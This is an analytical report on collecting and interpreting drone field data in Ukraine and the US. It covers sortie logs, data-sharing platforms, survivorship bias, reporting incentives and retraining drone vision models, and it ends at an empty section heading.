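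Engineers who visit a unit can ask questions that aren't on any form. They might see a soldier carrying batteries next to a stove, or find that everyone ignores a warning because it appears on every flight. Ukraine is trying to make this contact routine. The news site LB.ua reported in June 2026 that a technology platform started by the Third Army Corps was setting up a group in which manufacturers could try their products in combat and adapt them to soldiers' needs.

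But a company has few engineers, and sending them to the front risks their lives. The engineers see only a few units, probably the ones most interested in new equipment, and they may fix problems that ordinary crews could not. The Army kept manufacturers away from soldiers at Fort Irwin for that reason.

### A minimum record for one sortie

Each method has gaps, so a useful record combines several. The table lists the minimum data engineers would need from one sortie by the scout drone to distinguish a software fault from jamming or an operator's mistake.

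| Field | What to record | Why engineers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Software and model version | Exact versions of the flight software, vision model and settings, with the drone's serial number | To rerun the same software, and to see whether failures began with an update |
| Time | One clock for every entry, and the time since the last restart | To establish whether the link failed before or after the drone turned |
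| Position source | Whether the drone was using satellites, its camera or motion sensors, and every switch between them | To separate blocked or false satellite signals from an error in navigation software |
| Link quality | Signal strength, background noise and lost messages in each direction | To separate jamming from a hill or a faulty antenna |
| Sensor input around each decision | The picture the model used, several seconds of video on either side, and the model's output and score | To see whether the camera, the model or a later step caused the error |
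| Operator commands | Each command as sent and as received, who or what sent it, and the drone's mode | To separate an operator's mistake from a command that was lost, altered or ignored |
| Outcome and who confirmed it | Returned, lost, hit, missed or unknown, with the name of the confirming unit and its evidence | To check the drone's own report against ground truth |

The entry for link quality needs to include both signal strength and background noise. When a drone flies behind a ridge, the signal from its operator weakens while the noise stays about the same, whereas a jammer raises the noise. If the entry contains only "link lost", analysts can't tell from it whether the cause was terrain or jamming.

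The position source can reveal spoofing, in which an enemy transmits false satellite signals. If the satellite position jumps 800 metres in one second but the motion sensors measure no acceleration, the satellite signal is almost certainly false. If the satellite and motion data agree but the software still calculates a position 800 metres away, engineers should suspect the software.

Data on operator commands matters because people and machines can send the same message. A record of who or what sent each command would immediately show the source of one like the accidental command that led a drone boat to capsize its towboat in 2025.

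The telemetry fields are most useful when read together. Suppose the drone leaves its search area, flies east for three minutes and disappears. If the telemetry includes a command from the operator's tablet to fly to a point to the east, the operator probably made a mistake. If there was no command, the link was clear and the satellite position was correct, the software is the most likely cause. If noise rose sharply just before the turn, jamming seems to be the cause.

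But jamming may not be the only cause. If the drone is supposed to return to its launch point when it loses the link, and older versions of the software did so under the same jamming, then the jamming triggered a software fault that engineers can repair. The version number lets engineers make this comparison. If the crew had written only "lost to jamming", the report would have hidden the fault.

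The full record is small enough to store on the drone but too big to transmit. For each decision, one uncompressed picture takes about 6.2 megabytes, and ten seconds of compressed video before and after take another 12.5. With 20 decisions and 18 megabytes of flight measurements, the total is about 400 megabytes, which would take almost nine hours to send over a radio link of 100 kilobits per second. A sensible design would transmit a few hundred bytes at each important event, such as the mode, position source and noise level, so that engineers have a short record even if the drone never lands. The drone would store the rest for download by cable after landing.

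### How Ukraine collects video and confirms strikes

Ukraine gathers more data from drones in combat than any other country has described publicly. Some of the collection began outside the government with OCHI, a non-profit system that brought together video from more than 15,000 frontline drone crews. Its founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev, said in December 2024 that OCHI had stored two million hours of video since 2022 (Reuters, carried by RNZ, 2024).

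The main official system is DELTA, which combines a digital map of the battlefield with video, reports and tools for commanders. Troops add more than 8 million objects to the map each month, and the system carries more than 75,000 video streams a day, according to *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026).

Most of this video probably never reaches an archive in full. Ritters (2026), in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*, reports that Ukraine adds more than five terabytes of footage a day to a collection it is opening to allies. At five megabits per second, five terabytes hold about 2,200 hours of video, or less than two minutes for each of DELTA's daily streams. The figures may cover different systems, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a person or program selects what to keep.

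DELTA also supports the Army of Drones Bonus programme, or ePoints. A unit receives points for each Russian soldier it kills or incapacitates and each piece of equipment it destroys, and can exchange the points for more drones in a government online market. An infantryman was worth 12 points in 2025, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, now defence minister. The Washington Post reports that each claim needs at least two supporting videos.

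Soldiers who collect field data often do the paperwork while someone else benefits. This programme solves that problem by giving drones to crews that upload their videos. According to *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes 'viral'*, Fedorov said the videos show which targets units hit, how far from the front line, and with which drones. Officials can use them to learn which drones succeed at which distances. However, a drone that crashes on the way earns no points, so the programme mainly documents successes.

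The monthly number of confirmed drone strikes in DELTA rose from 105,798 in January 2026 to 200,218 in June. These figures include drones shot down as well as strikes on soldiers, vehicles, weapons and shelters. The increase may reflect more strikes, more participating units or more complete reporting. The increase alone is not evidence about reliability, because the ministry does not compare the number of strikes with the number of attempts.

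The ministry may also be collecting that number. At the end of January, Fedorov ordered the armed forces to adopt Mission Control, a part of DELTA that covers reconnaissance, strikes, minelaying, supply and evacuation by drone. Crews had filed more than 150,000 mission reports by early March, and every corps was using the system by the end of March. Mission Control replaced forms 5.31 and 5.32, and commanders can see a summary within minutes. If crews record unsuccessful missions as carefully as successful ones, the system could provide the exposure data that a list of strikes lacks.

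It is less clear whether Mission Control's data can show why a drone failed. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Mykhailo Fedorov signs order to launch Mission Control* lists the drone type, launch point, route and mission as entries, and the ministry's later descriptions add results. None of them mentions the software version, position source or link quality, though the form itself may well include more fields. With only the published entries, an analyst could find that one type of drone often fails near a certain town but could not tell whether a jammer or a software update was the cause.

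### The Dataroom, Avengers Labs and access for allies

Ukraine lets companies work with some of its combat data in two main places. One is the Brave1 Dataroom, named after the government's defence technology agency. It runs on software from the American company Palantir, according to Digital State's *Ukraine launches Brave1 Dataroom with Palantir to train AI models*. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* reports that more than 100 Ukrainian companies had access by June 2026. Companies must pass a security check to get access.

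The Dataroom includes ordinary and thermal pictures of aerial targets that soldiers collected in different weather, at different times of day and with different sensors. Its main purpose is to help companies build drones that intercept Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. Developers can use the data to train and test models.

The other place, Avengers Labs, covers more kinds of targets. It has 5 million labelled frames of tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones, most of them from DELTA, according to *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, August 2026). Applicants must have no Russian owners or managers, no business in Russia, no sanctions against them, and no presence in occupied territory. Those that pass sign a licence agreement with the ministry.

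The ministry used the same frames to train a system that detects targets in DELTA's video. It says the system finds 70% of all enemy targets in real time and processes more than 100,000 streams a month. If the ministry counts streams the same way in both announcements, that is about 4% of the video that passes through DELTA. The 70% is a recall figure, so someone must have determined how many targets the videos contained, but the ministry does not explain how.

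Fedorov announced in March 2026 that allies could also train their drone software on Ukraine's data (Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models* (2026)). Ritters describes this as "direct access" to more than two million hours of footage, but Yurii Myronenko, the ministry's inspector general, told UNITED24 Media that developers send their code to a secure platform, which trains the model. They cannot copy or extract the data. Outside firms audit the platform's security every year.

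Britain signed an agreement in August to become the first foreign partner in Avengers Labs. The UK Government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* names three British companies in pilot projects: Sintela, Mind Foundry and Skyral. One project turns buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that detect intruders at military bases, and another explores low-power AI chips for drones. *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said Britain might also use the data to identify targets and support decisions. *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that by late September, Ukraine was prepared to let up to 12 British defence companies train models on the platform.

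These arrangements protect secrets, but they may make it harder to learn from failures. Suppose a company trains a model on the platform and the model scores 80%. Engineers would want to look at the pictures it got wrong, which might all show trucks under nets. If they receive only the score, they can't find that pattern. The published terms do not specify how much of the data a foreign developer can view.

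Most of the shared data also describes targets rather than the drones' own failures. Five million frames can train a model to recognize a camouflaged howitzer, but developers need separate field feedback to learn that a drone's battery froze or that its navigation software made an error after losing the satellite signal.

Foreign companies can get some data through Test in Ukraine, a programme that Brave1 launched in 2025. A company can bring its product and adjust it during the trials, or ship it and brief Brave1 online. If the company ships it, Brave1 runs the trials and sends back a detailed report, a spokesperson told DSEI Gateway. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Emerges as Global Battlefield Lab for Next Generation Drone Warfare* says that companies with a permit can use a proving ground with near-combat conditions, and that soldiers with frontline experience then suggest changes. Some companies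 also receive battlefield data.

By May 2026 dozens of companies were running tests, including some on the battlefield. Unlike tests on a proving ground, these expose a new drone to the responses of Russian troops.

Developers who work with Ukrainian data are less impressed by its volume than the officials who announce it. More than a dozen developers, drone makers and military insiders told Euromaidan Press that the data's quality varies a lot. It is often scattered among units and databases, and Walrus said that cleaning and labelling it, along with training the model, takes the most time and money. Another National Guard developer, "Jack", said that spotting a Shahed at long range and tracking a small quadcopter at 200 metres require different training. A company could therefore have millions of frames but very few that help with its own drone.

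### American data and who owns it

American developers can also buy footage from the war. In June 2026 Enabled Intelligence, a data-labelling company in Virginia, offered more than 500,000 hours of drone video from Ukraine to approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries. According to DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026), the labels cover aerial objects, types of vehicle and activity on the ground.

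Peter Kant, the company's chief executive, said the footage includes "every weather condition, every terrain type" and situations that a simulation cannot reproduce. Half a million hours of real video is a better sample of the war than most developers could collect themselves. But nobody can tell from the number of hours how well it covers conditions such as fog or snow, and Kant did not disclose where the footage came from. A buyer would need to know which units and drones recorded it, and when, to judge whether it resembles the place where a new system will operate.

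The collection has the same limitation as Avengers Labs. It can help train a vision model, but an American company that wants to know why its own drone crashed needs records from that drone, and DefenseScoop's description mentions no flight logs, operator commands or software versions.

Obtaining data from systems in use can be difficult even for the US government. The Department of Defense guidebook tells testers to expect some companies to claim that key data is proprietary and refuse to share it with independent government evaluators. Companies may also use their own labels and file formats, because contracts often impose no common standard. For example, one company might count a landing that the operator cancelled as an "abort", while another uses the word only when the software cancels it, so testers would learn very little from comparing the two totals. The guidebook does not estimate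 how often companies refuse to share data.

American procurement rules have long based the government's rights in technical data and software mainly on who paid for development. If the government paid for everything, it normally gets unlimited rights and can give the data and software to a competitor. If the company paid, the government's rights are much narrower. If both paid, the government can generally use the data for its own purposes, including competitive purchases, and its rights usually become unlimited after five years. A company that develops a drone with investors' money and then sells the finished product therefore keeps much more control over its data and software.

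The people who wrote these rules mainly had drawings, manuals and computer code in mind, so a log from a combat flight is harder to classify. Soldiers create the log by flying the drone, but the values in it may reveal how the company's software works. Legal rights to the log do not help the Army if it never leaves the company's servers, or if the Army has the memory card but not the decryption key. The contract has to require the company to deliver the logs in a format that government engineers can read.

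Companies have a reasonable argument for keeping some of this data private, because a detailed record of what the software detected and why it acted could help a rival copy the software. The government could address this by letting independent testers study the logs in a secure facility without sharing them with other companies, much as Ukraine lets developers use combat video without copying it. In Ukraine, though, the ministry controls the data and companies apply for access, whereas an American evaluator may have to ask the company for the logs.

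Secrecy within the government is another obstacle. The guidebook lists the conflict between sharing data and protecting classified information as a problem for testers. For instance, a log of a drone's response to an enemy jammer may be classified because it reveals what American forces know about the jammer. If the engineer who wrote the navigation software has no clearance, the government may have the log but be unable to show it to the person who could fix the fault.

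The Army could most easily settle these questions before it buys a drone, when it can ask several companies to deliver the minimum sortie record and choose another supplier if one refuses. Once it has bought 1,000 drones with encrypted logs and trained crews to fly them, the manufacturer has much less reason to agree.

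## How can field data mislead?

Engineers get most of their field records from drones that worked well enough to fly home, and from crews who had the time and a reason to write something down. When a drone burns, its log can be lost with it, even if a contract requires the company to hand over its logs. Engineers who treat the surviving records as a fair sample may repair a minor fault and leave a dangerous one in place.

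### Drones that do not come back

Suppose a unit sends out 100 scout drones and 40 return. Mechanics find a cracked motor mount on 4 of the 40, or 10%, but nobody has inspected the 60 that didn't return. The share of all 100 drones with a cracked mount could be anywhere from 4%, if none of the missing drones had one, to 64%, if all of them did.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, by the economist Charles Manski (2026), sets out a general method for drawing conclusions from incomplete data. In the drone example, the overall rate is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6x, where x is the unknown rate among the lost drones. Since x can be anything from 0 to 100%, the overall rate can be anything from 4% to 64%. Flying more drones does not narrow this range. If 4,000 of 10,000 drones return and 400 of those have cracks, the range is still 4% to 64%, because 60% of the drones are still missing.

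The figure of 10% is right only if cracks are as common among the lost drones as among the returned ones. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random", and Manski considers it rarely credible for observational data. It is especially doubtful here because a cracked mount can bring a drone down. A safer assumption is that a crack never makes a drone more likely to return. Then x is at least 10%, and the range becomes 10% to 64%.

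Manski recounts that the statistician William Cochran, who helped propose a similar worst-case calculation in 1954, later judged the ranges it produced too wide to be useful. But even a range this wide shows that the unit would learn much more from a few wrecks than from another batch of returned drones.

Suppose the unit picks 15 of the 60 lost drones at random, recovers them and finds cracks in 6, or 40%. About 24 of the 60 therefore probably had cracks. Adding the 4 returned drones with cracks gives an overall estimate of 28%, almost three times the first figure. The sample is small, so the 95% interval runs from about 16% to 42%, but the new estimate is still much better than the first.

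Medical researchers have used the same remedy. *Estimated mortality on HIV treatment among active patients* (Holmes, Sikazwe and colleagues, 2018) covered 165,464 adults in Zambia, and clinics had lost touch with 28,111 of them. Health workers tried to trace a random sample of 2,892 of these missing patients and found out whether 2,163 were alive. Including the results raised the estimate of deaths within two years from 1.9% to 7.0%.

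Adding the newly discovered cases to the old total is not enough, as a Kenyan programme shows. According to *Sampling-Based Approaches to Improve Estimation of Mortality among Patient Dropouts*, one-year mortality was 1.7% in the clinics' records, 2.8% once staff added the deaths they had found, and 9.2% once they also allowed for the lost patients nobody had found. In the drone example, adding the 6 cracked wrecks to the 4 cracked returns would give 10% again.

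But a random sample of wrecks is hard to get. Soldiers recover the drones that come down near their own positions, which may have failed for different reasons from those that fell behind enemy lines. *Double sampling for informatively missing data* (2022), a paper on gaps in medical records, warns that researchers cannot learn about a group that the follow-up systematically leaves out. If the 15 recovered drones are simply the easiest to reach, the unit knows of 10 cracked drones and has never seen another 45, so the range is 10% to 55%. An army could avoid part of this problem by choosing some sorties at random before take-off and having those drones transmit vibration readings throughout the flight. Jamming would still leave gaps, but where a drone fell would matter less.

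### Wald's missing aircraft

Survivors may still provide some information about wrecks that nobody can recover. The mathematician Abraham Wald worked on this problem for the American military during the Second World War, and his memoranda appeared much later as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980).

In one of his invented examples, 400 bombers go out and 359 return. Of those, 240 have no hits, 68 have one, 29 have two, 12 have three and 10 have four. Wald assumed that enemy fire brought down all 41 missing planes, so 160 planes took at least one hit. If a plane survives each hit with probability q, the 68 survivors with one hit represent 68/q planes that took one hit, the 29 with two represent 29/q², and so on. The total must equal 160:

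68/q + 29/q² + 12/q³ + 10/q⁴ = 160

The solution is about 0.85, so each hit has a 15% chance of bringing the plane down. Wald then compared the share of hits on each part of the returning planes with that part's share of the area. The engines made up 26.9% of the area but had only 19.3% of the hits, presumably because some planes hit there had crashed. The chance of surviving an engine hit is 0.85 × 19.3/26.9, or 61%, compared with 95% for a fuselage hit. The raw counts of 78 fuselage hits and 39 engine hits might therefore mislead someone into armouring the fuselage.

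Casselman's *The Legend of Abraham Wald* found very little evidence for the popular story that Wald persuaded the generals to put armour on the engines, and Wald's memoranda contain no advice about armour. However, W. Allen Wallis, who ran Wald's research group, later recalled that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits on returning planes.

Wald also explained that if every hit on the returning planes is in one area, his method cannot show whether the enemy never hits the other area or every hit there is fatal. He proposed firing dummy bullets at a plane to find out how hits spread over it. The same problem arises if no returned drone has a frozen battery. The batteries may never freeze, or every drone with a frozen battery may have crashed. Testing a drone in a cold chamber for a day would help settle the question.

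When Wald relaxed his assumption that earlier hits do not weaken a plane, he got ranges instead of single figures. In one example, the chance of surviving a first hit was between 84% and 97%. In *Gone with the Planes*, Fe (2022) regards this as a forerunner of Manski's approach. Analysts later applied Wald's methods to data from the Korean and Vietnam wars.

### Attacks that nobody saw

The result of an attack is also hard to establish if the drone sends no video. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described a trial of fully autonomous drones held two years earlier. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), ten quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar to find and attack targets by themselves. They had no radio link and sent back no pictures. Piloted drones inspected the area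 afterwards, and the Ukrainians concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that the claim comes from Kokhanovskyy alone and that Kyiv has not confirmed it. Even if his account is accurate, it reveals little about how well the drones worked. Video of a body shows that someone died but usually not which weapon killed him, especially on a heavily contested part of the front. If each of the three targets took one drone, the other seven are unaccounted for and may have crashed, attacked a wreck or flown somewhere that nobody inspected.

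Nobody can calculate the drones' precision without knowing what each one attacked, or their recall without knowing how many soldiers and vehicles were in the area. The evidence is weakest on whether the drones attacked the wrong targets. Kokhanovskyy said that "everything it sees will be killed", which would include a civilian or a Ukrainian soldier. The inspection would have revealed such a mistake only if a camera passed over the victim and the people watching could tell who it was. The lack of reported wrongful deaths is therefore very weak evidence that none occurred.

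Too little is known about the trial to support the firm conclusions that others have drawn from it. OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, calls it the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems killing people in combat. Tom's Hardware mentions an academic who concluded that the attack must have shown that drones are more effective with humans in the loop.

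The victims of a more recent attack are much better documented, because rescue workers in a city can reach the scene and identify the dead. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones hit a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times report that an experimental AI system had guided the drone entirely by itself. The victims' identities alone do not show whether the software mistook the station for something else or attacked what its operators had intended.

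Analysts sometimes treat an operator's approval as ground truth, assuming the operator checked the target. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* warns that tired operators may approve suggestions they have no time to examine. Ukraine's Avengers software, for example, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, which is more than one a minute around the clock. The Cipher Brief therefore recommends treating approval rates near 100% under heavy load as a warning sign.

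An army can partly compensate by having a second analyst judge a random sample of attacks without seeing the software's answer or the operator's. It can also slip pictures whose contents it already knows in among those the operators review. If operators approve 30 out of 100 pictures of farm tractors as tanks, their other approvals deserve little trust. For attacks without usable video, analysts should record "unknown" and report how many there are instead of leaving them out.

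### Different causes that look the same

Wald's calculation depended on his assumption that enemy fire caused every loss. Casselman points out that mechanical failures also killed many airmen. If 10 of the 41 missing bombers had crashed from mechanical trouble without being hit, the right-hand side of Wald's equation would be 150 instead of 160, and the estimated chance that a hit brings down a plane would fall from 15% to about 12%.

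Drone crews have the same difficulty identifying the cause of a failure, with less evidence. Jamming, a faulty compass, a strong wind and a mistyped destination can all make a drone drift off course and vanish from the screen. In a sector with heavy jamming, the crew will blame the jammer and usually be right, so a faulty compass can go unnoticed.

Engineers can also confuse causes when they compare two groups of drones. This can happen if an army gives new navigation software mainly to units that face heavy jamming, because they need it most.

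| Conditions | Losses with old software | Losses with new software |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy jamming | 40 of 100 sorties (40%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |
| Little jamming | 20 of 400 (5%) | 3 of 100 (3%) |
| All sorties | 60 of 500 (12%) | 123 of 500 (25%) |

Drones with the new software were lost less often than those with the old, both with and without heavy jamming. Their overall loss rate was twice as high only because they flew most of their sorties under heavy jamming. If each version had flown half its sorties under heavy jamming, the loss rates would have been 22.5% for the old software and 16.5% for the new.

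The remedy is to compare sorties flown in similar conditions, which is possible only if the drones recorded those conditions. If an army logs jamming but not wind, it may still blame the software for failures caused by wind. Where the choice makes little difference to the crews' safety, commanders can assign the two versions at random, which tends to balance even the conditions that nobody recorded. Engineers can then try to reproduce the suspected cause in a controlled test.

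### What people gain from a report

Ukraine's ePoints programme rewards units for confirmed strikes with credit for new equipment. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* reports that units had ordered about 14 billion hryvnias' worth of equipment in a year, and that roughly 95% of drone units were using the deliveries. The office of the President of Ukraine (2026) also described ePoints as a way to assess how effective drone units are. The same strike reports therefore determine both what a unit receives and how well it appears to perform.

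The videos that crews must upload are a strong safeguard against invented strikes (DroneXL, 2025), but real strikes without footage go uncounted. Denys N., a pilot in the 152nd Jaeger Brigade, told The New Voice of Ukraine that crews get no points without video. His crew had recently hit 11 infantrymen, 7 motorcycles and 3 other vehicles, and needed footage to get credit for them. A crew with the same hits but no usable footage would look less successful than it was.

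Point values can also influence which targets crews attack and film. Janes reports that a unit gets 20 points for immobilising a tank and 40 for destroying it, so a crew has a reason to send another drone at a tank that can no longer move. On 4 December 2026 the defence ministry announced that short-range air defence units would earn five times the usual points for hitting jet-powered Geran-4 and Geran-5 drones, as Laichter (2026) reports in *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*. A later rise in confirmed hits on jets could mean that the interceptors have improved or that Russia is sending more jets, but it could also mean that crews are choosing jets over slower drones and taking more care to film the hits.

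The programme's purpose can distort the data more subtly. The New Voice of Ukraine describes that purpose as sending more equipment to the units that make the best use of it, which is a sensible way to distribute scarce drones. But a unit under heavy jamming may earn fewer points, receive fewer drones and so contribute fewer records. The data would then underrepresent the conditions in which drones fail most.

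Manufacturers have reasons to present results favourably. *Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that Kokhanovskyy wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous targeting and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors. These interests are a good reason to ask for the launch records and the inspection video before relying on his account of the trial, though they do not make it false.

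Officers may misreport the cause of losses to avoid blame. A commander who loses 12 drones in a week because the crews had too little training might report enemy jamming instead. The engineers might then spend months on a better antenna while the next crews make the same mistakes. It is hard to know how common this is, because a false report of jamming looks just like a true one.

Armies can reduce these pressures by keeping failure reports separate from discipline. American civil aviation has done something similar since 1976. Pilots send confidential reports to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. These reports help reveal hazards, but they are a poor measure of how often hazards occur because pilots choose what to report. An army could measure rates by awarding a few points for every complete sortie record,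 whether or not the drone succeeded. It would have to check a sample against launch records, or some units might fly easy sorties just to file the records.

### Decoys and contaminated data

An enemy can also distort field data by using decoys. Suppose a crew films itself destroying 50 apparent howitzers, but 10 are inflatable decoys. The crew destroyed only 40 real guns, so a count of 50 is 25% too high. If developers train a vision model on all 50 videos as examples of howitzers, the model learns to identify decoys as real guns and may send more drones after them. Each new video of an exploding decoy would then seem to confirm that the model works.

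The enemy can also hide a capability until it matters. If it uses its best jammer only during major attacks, the loss rate from months of quiet sorties will understate losses on the day of an attack. Someone who gains access to the data can also tamper with it directly, which engineers call data poisoning. Changing a small number of labels or pictures can teach a model a specific mistake while leaving its average score almost unchanged.

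Developers can make both kinds of contamination harder by recording where each item came from and limiting how much any one source contributes to training. They can also train the model with and without a new batch of data and compare the results on a protected set of pictures with independently checked labels. A sudden change in results for one type of target is a reason to examine the batch. But the protected set becomes outdated and will not include a decoy the enemy introduced last week, so somebody still has to inspect some of the supposed targets by other means.

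### Faults that crews learn to avoid

Field data can also mislead because soldiers learn to work around a system's faults. Suppose crews fly the scout drone that misjudges its height over still water across a lake 100 times in May and lose 10 drones. They then start flying around the lake, so in June they cross it only twice and lose none. Headquarters sees losses over water fall from 10 to 0 and may credit a software update that arrived at the end of May.

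Nobody has fixed the fault. Two crossings without a loss are consistent with a failure rate as high as 78%, at the 95% confidence level. The losses will begin again when a new brigade takes over the sector or a commander needs a drone on the far shore quickly. The detour also shortens every search and uses up battery power, and neither effect appears in any count of failures.

Analysts can catch this if they record exposure along with losses, so that the June figure reads "0 of 2" instead of "0". They also need records of which missions crews cancelled or rerouted, and why. The simplest source is the crews, who can usually say right away where they would not fly the drone. However, a form that covers only failures has no place for that answer.

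## How does a field report become a change in the system?

Suppose crews tell a visiting engineer that they never fly the scout drone across a lake, because it misjudges its height over still water and falls in. That report is enough to start a repair, but the engineers still have to find the cause, change the system, test the change and get it to every unit. A mistake at any stage can leave the crews no better off.

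### From report to repair

The developer first sorts its reports by severity. The Pentagon's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, has four severity grades, from catastrophic to negligible, and rates the likelihood of each hazard separately. A team that worked through the most common complaints first would deal with 40 reports of a tablet freezing for ten seconds before three reports of a drone going down in a lake. The grade should also reflect the worst a fault could plausibly do, because a serious fault may not have caused any harm yet. The Patriot's timing error, for example, had caused no known tracking failure when officials first saw it in the Israeli data.

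Next, the developer warns users and gives them a workaround, so that crews don't keep losing drones while they wait for the repair. A workaround may take an hour to write, while the repair takes weeks. An instruction such as "fly around water more than 20 metres wide" is suitable, because the workaround should be more specific than the Patriot warning of 1991. Somebody also has to withdraw the warning once the repair arrives, or crews may keep taking the detour for months.

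Engineers then try to reproduce the failure, first by running the recorded camera pictures through the same software version and then by flying over a pond. Suppose the drone drops on one crossing in ten. If the engineers skip this step, change the software and then see ten crossings without a drop, they have learned little, because the drone would have done the same with the old software about one time in three. But suppose they find that the drone drops on nine crossings in ten when the air is still and the sky overcast. Three clean crossings in those conditions after the change are strong evidence that it worked, since with the old software the drone would complete all three only about once in 1,000 tries.

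They also need the cause. In this case, the software keeps using the camera's height estimate even when the camera has found nothing to track. If a team stopped investigating after connecting the losses with lakes, it might mark every lake on the drone's map as forbidden. The drone would then avoid lakes but still drop onto a flooded field or fresh snow.

Most faults have several possible remedies.

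| Remedy | For the drone that drops into lakes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Use the air-pressure sensor when the camera finds too little to track | May change how the drone flies over land |
| Retrained model | Teach the vision model to recognise water and alert the navigation software | Needs new labelled pictures and will still miss some water |
| Hardware | Fit a radar that measures height directly | Adds weight and cost, and the army must refit existing drones |
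| Training | Teach crews to take manual control over water | Fails when the radio link drops |
| Limit on use | Ban flights over water | The platoon cannot search the far shore |

A developer can combine these remedies, for example by banning flights over water today, changing the software next month and adding the radar to the next production batch. If nobody compares the options, a software company may choose a software change and an army may choose more training, because those are the remedies they control. Crews can also narrow the choice too early by asking for a specific remedy, such as a bigger antenna, which may address the wrong fault. *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that Ukrainian units tend to describe the problem and leave the design to engineers.

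The team then tests the change. It checks that the drone can now cross water, and it runs regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that the change hasn't broken anything that worked before. Without them, the team might not notice if the change also made the drone rely less on its camera over smooth sand, where the camera had been good enough.

A few units should get the update first. Suppose an army has 1,000 of these drones, and the update introduces a new fault that crashes one flight in 20. If every drone gets the update overnight and flies once, the army loses about 50. If only 50 drones get it, the army loses two or three on average, and it has a 92% chance of seeing at least one crash and stopping the release. It also needs to keep the old version ready to reinstall. However, the other 950 drones still have the original fault during the trial. If that fault is killing people,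 a trial of a day or two may be long enough. If it only freezes a tablet, the trial can last a month.

After the release, somebody has to confirm that the repair works in use. To do that, they need to know which drones have the new version. The Army released its Patriot correction nine days before the attack on Dhahran, but the battery there didn't have it. They also need enough lake crossings to judge by. If the old software lost one drone in ten crossings, units would have to make 29 crossings without a loss to rule out the old rate with 95% confidence. Crews who have learned to avoid lakes will not make those crossings unless someone asks them to.

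Finally, the team adds still water to the simulator and the recorded flights to its regression tests. Otherwise the fault may return when an engineer rewrites the height software or when the company builds its next drone.

### Retraining a model

When the fault is in a trained model, engineers have to change the data it learns from, because there is no faulty line of code to correct. Suppose analysts find that the scout drone often misses trucks under camouflage nets. The engineers collect field pictures of the trucks it missed, but they also need pictures of nets with nothing underneath. Without those, the model may learn that every net hides a truck.

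People then have to label the pictures, usually by drawing a box around each vehicle and naming it. If they label inconsistently, the model learns inconsistent rules. The Avengers team builds the software that analyses video in Ukraine's DELTA system. It relied partly on volunteers and private companies for this work, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers. The team wrote common standards for the labellers, covering details such as picture resolution and the season.

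Retraining a model on the new pictures alone can make it lose abilities it already had, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, so engineers mix old and new examples. But if they add 1,000 pictures of nets to a million old ones, the new pictures make up only about 0.1% of the total and may have little effect unless the training program uses them more often. Engineers find a good mixture largely by trial and error.

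The Avengers team limits the problem in another way, by training several small models, each for one kind of footage, such as video from a particular drone. CSIS reports that these were much more accurate than a single large model. Engineers can also retrain one model without changing the others, though they have many models to test and keep current.

An average score can hide a lost ability. In this invented example, engineers test the old and new models on the same 1,000 trucks.

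| Trucks in the test | Found by old model | Found by new model |
|---|---|---|
| 700 in the open | 644 (92%) | 651 (93%) |
| 200 under nets | 80 (40%) | 150 (75%) |
| 100 in snow | 80 (80%) | 50 (50%) |
| All 1,000 | 804 (80%) | 851 (85%) |

The new model is better overall and much better at finding trucks under nets, but it now misses half the trucks in snow. If the army releases it in July, the problem may go unnoticed until December. The engineers could add more snow pictures and retrain the model, or release it now with a note that it must not be used in winter. They can make that choice only if they have scored the model separately for each condition.

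They also have to reserve some of the field data for testing, which is easy to get wrong with video. Ten seconds of video at 30 frames a second gives 300 nearly identical pictures of one truck, and if a program divides the frames at random, the same truck ends up in both training and testing. Holding back whole sorties, preferably from a different unit or a later week, is safer. The Avengers team keeps a separate test set that includes, for example, the same type of tank in other colours, in bushes and under an anti-drone net.

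Even a well-chosen test set becomes outdated as the inputs a model receives shift away from those it was trained and tested on, a change called data drift. The Department of Defense guidebook therefore recommends updating the test data regularly as conditions and threats change.

Some systems may eventually adjust themselves during use, without engineers retraining them. The guidebook gives the example of a driverless vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and then learns to avoid brown surfaces. It might then no longer cross a ploughed field, and the change could be too subtle for its crew to notice. Test results describe such a vehicle only as it was when tested. If engineers instead retrain the model at a base and release a fixed version, they at least know which model they tested.

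### Project AMMO

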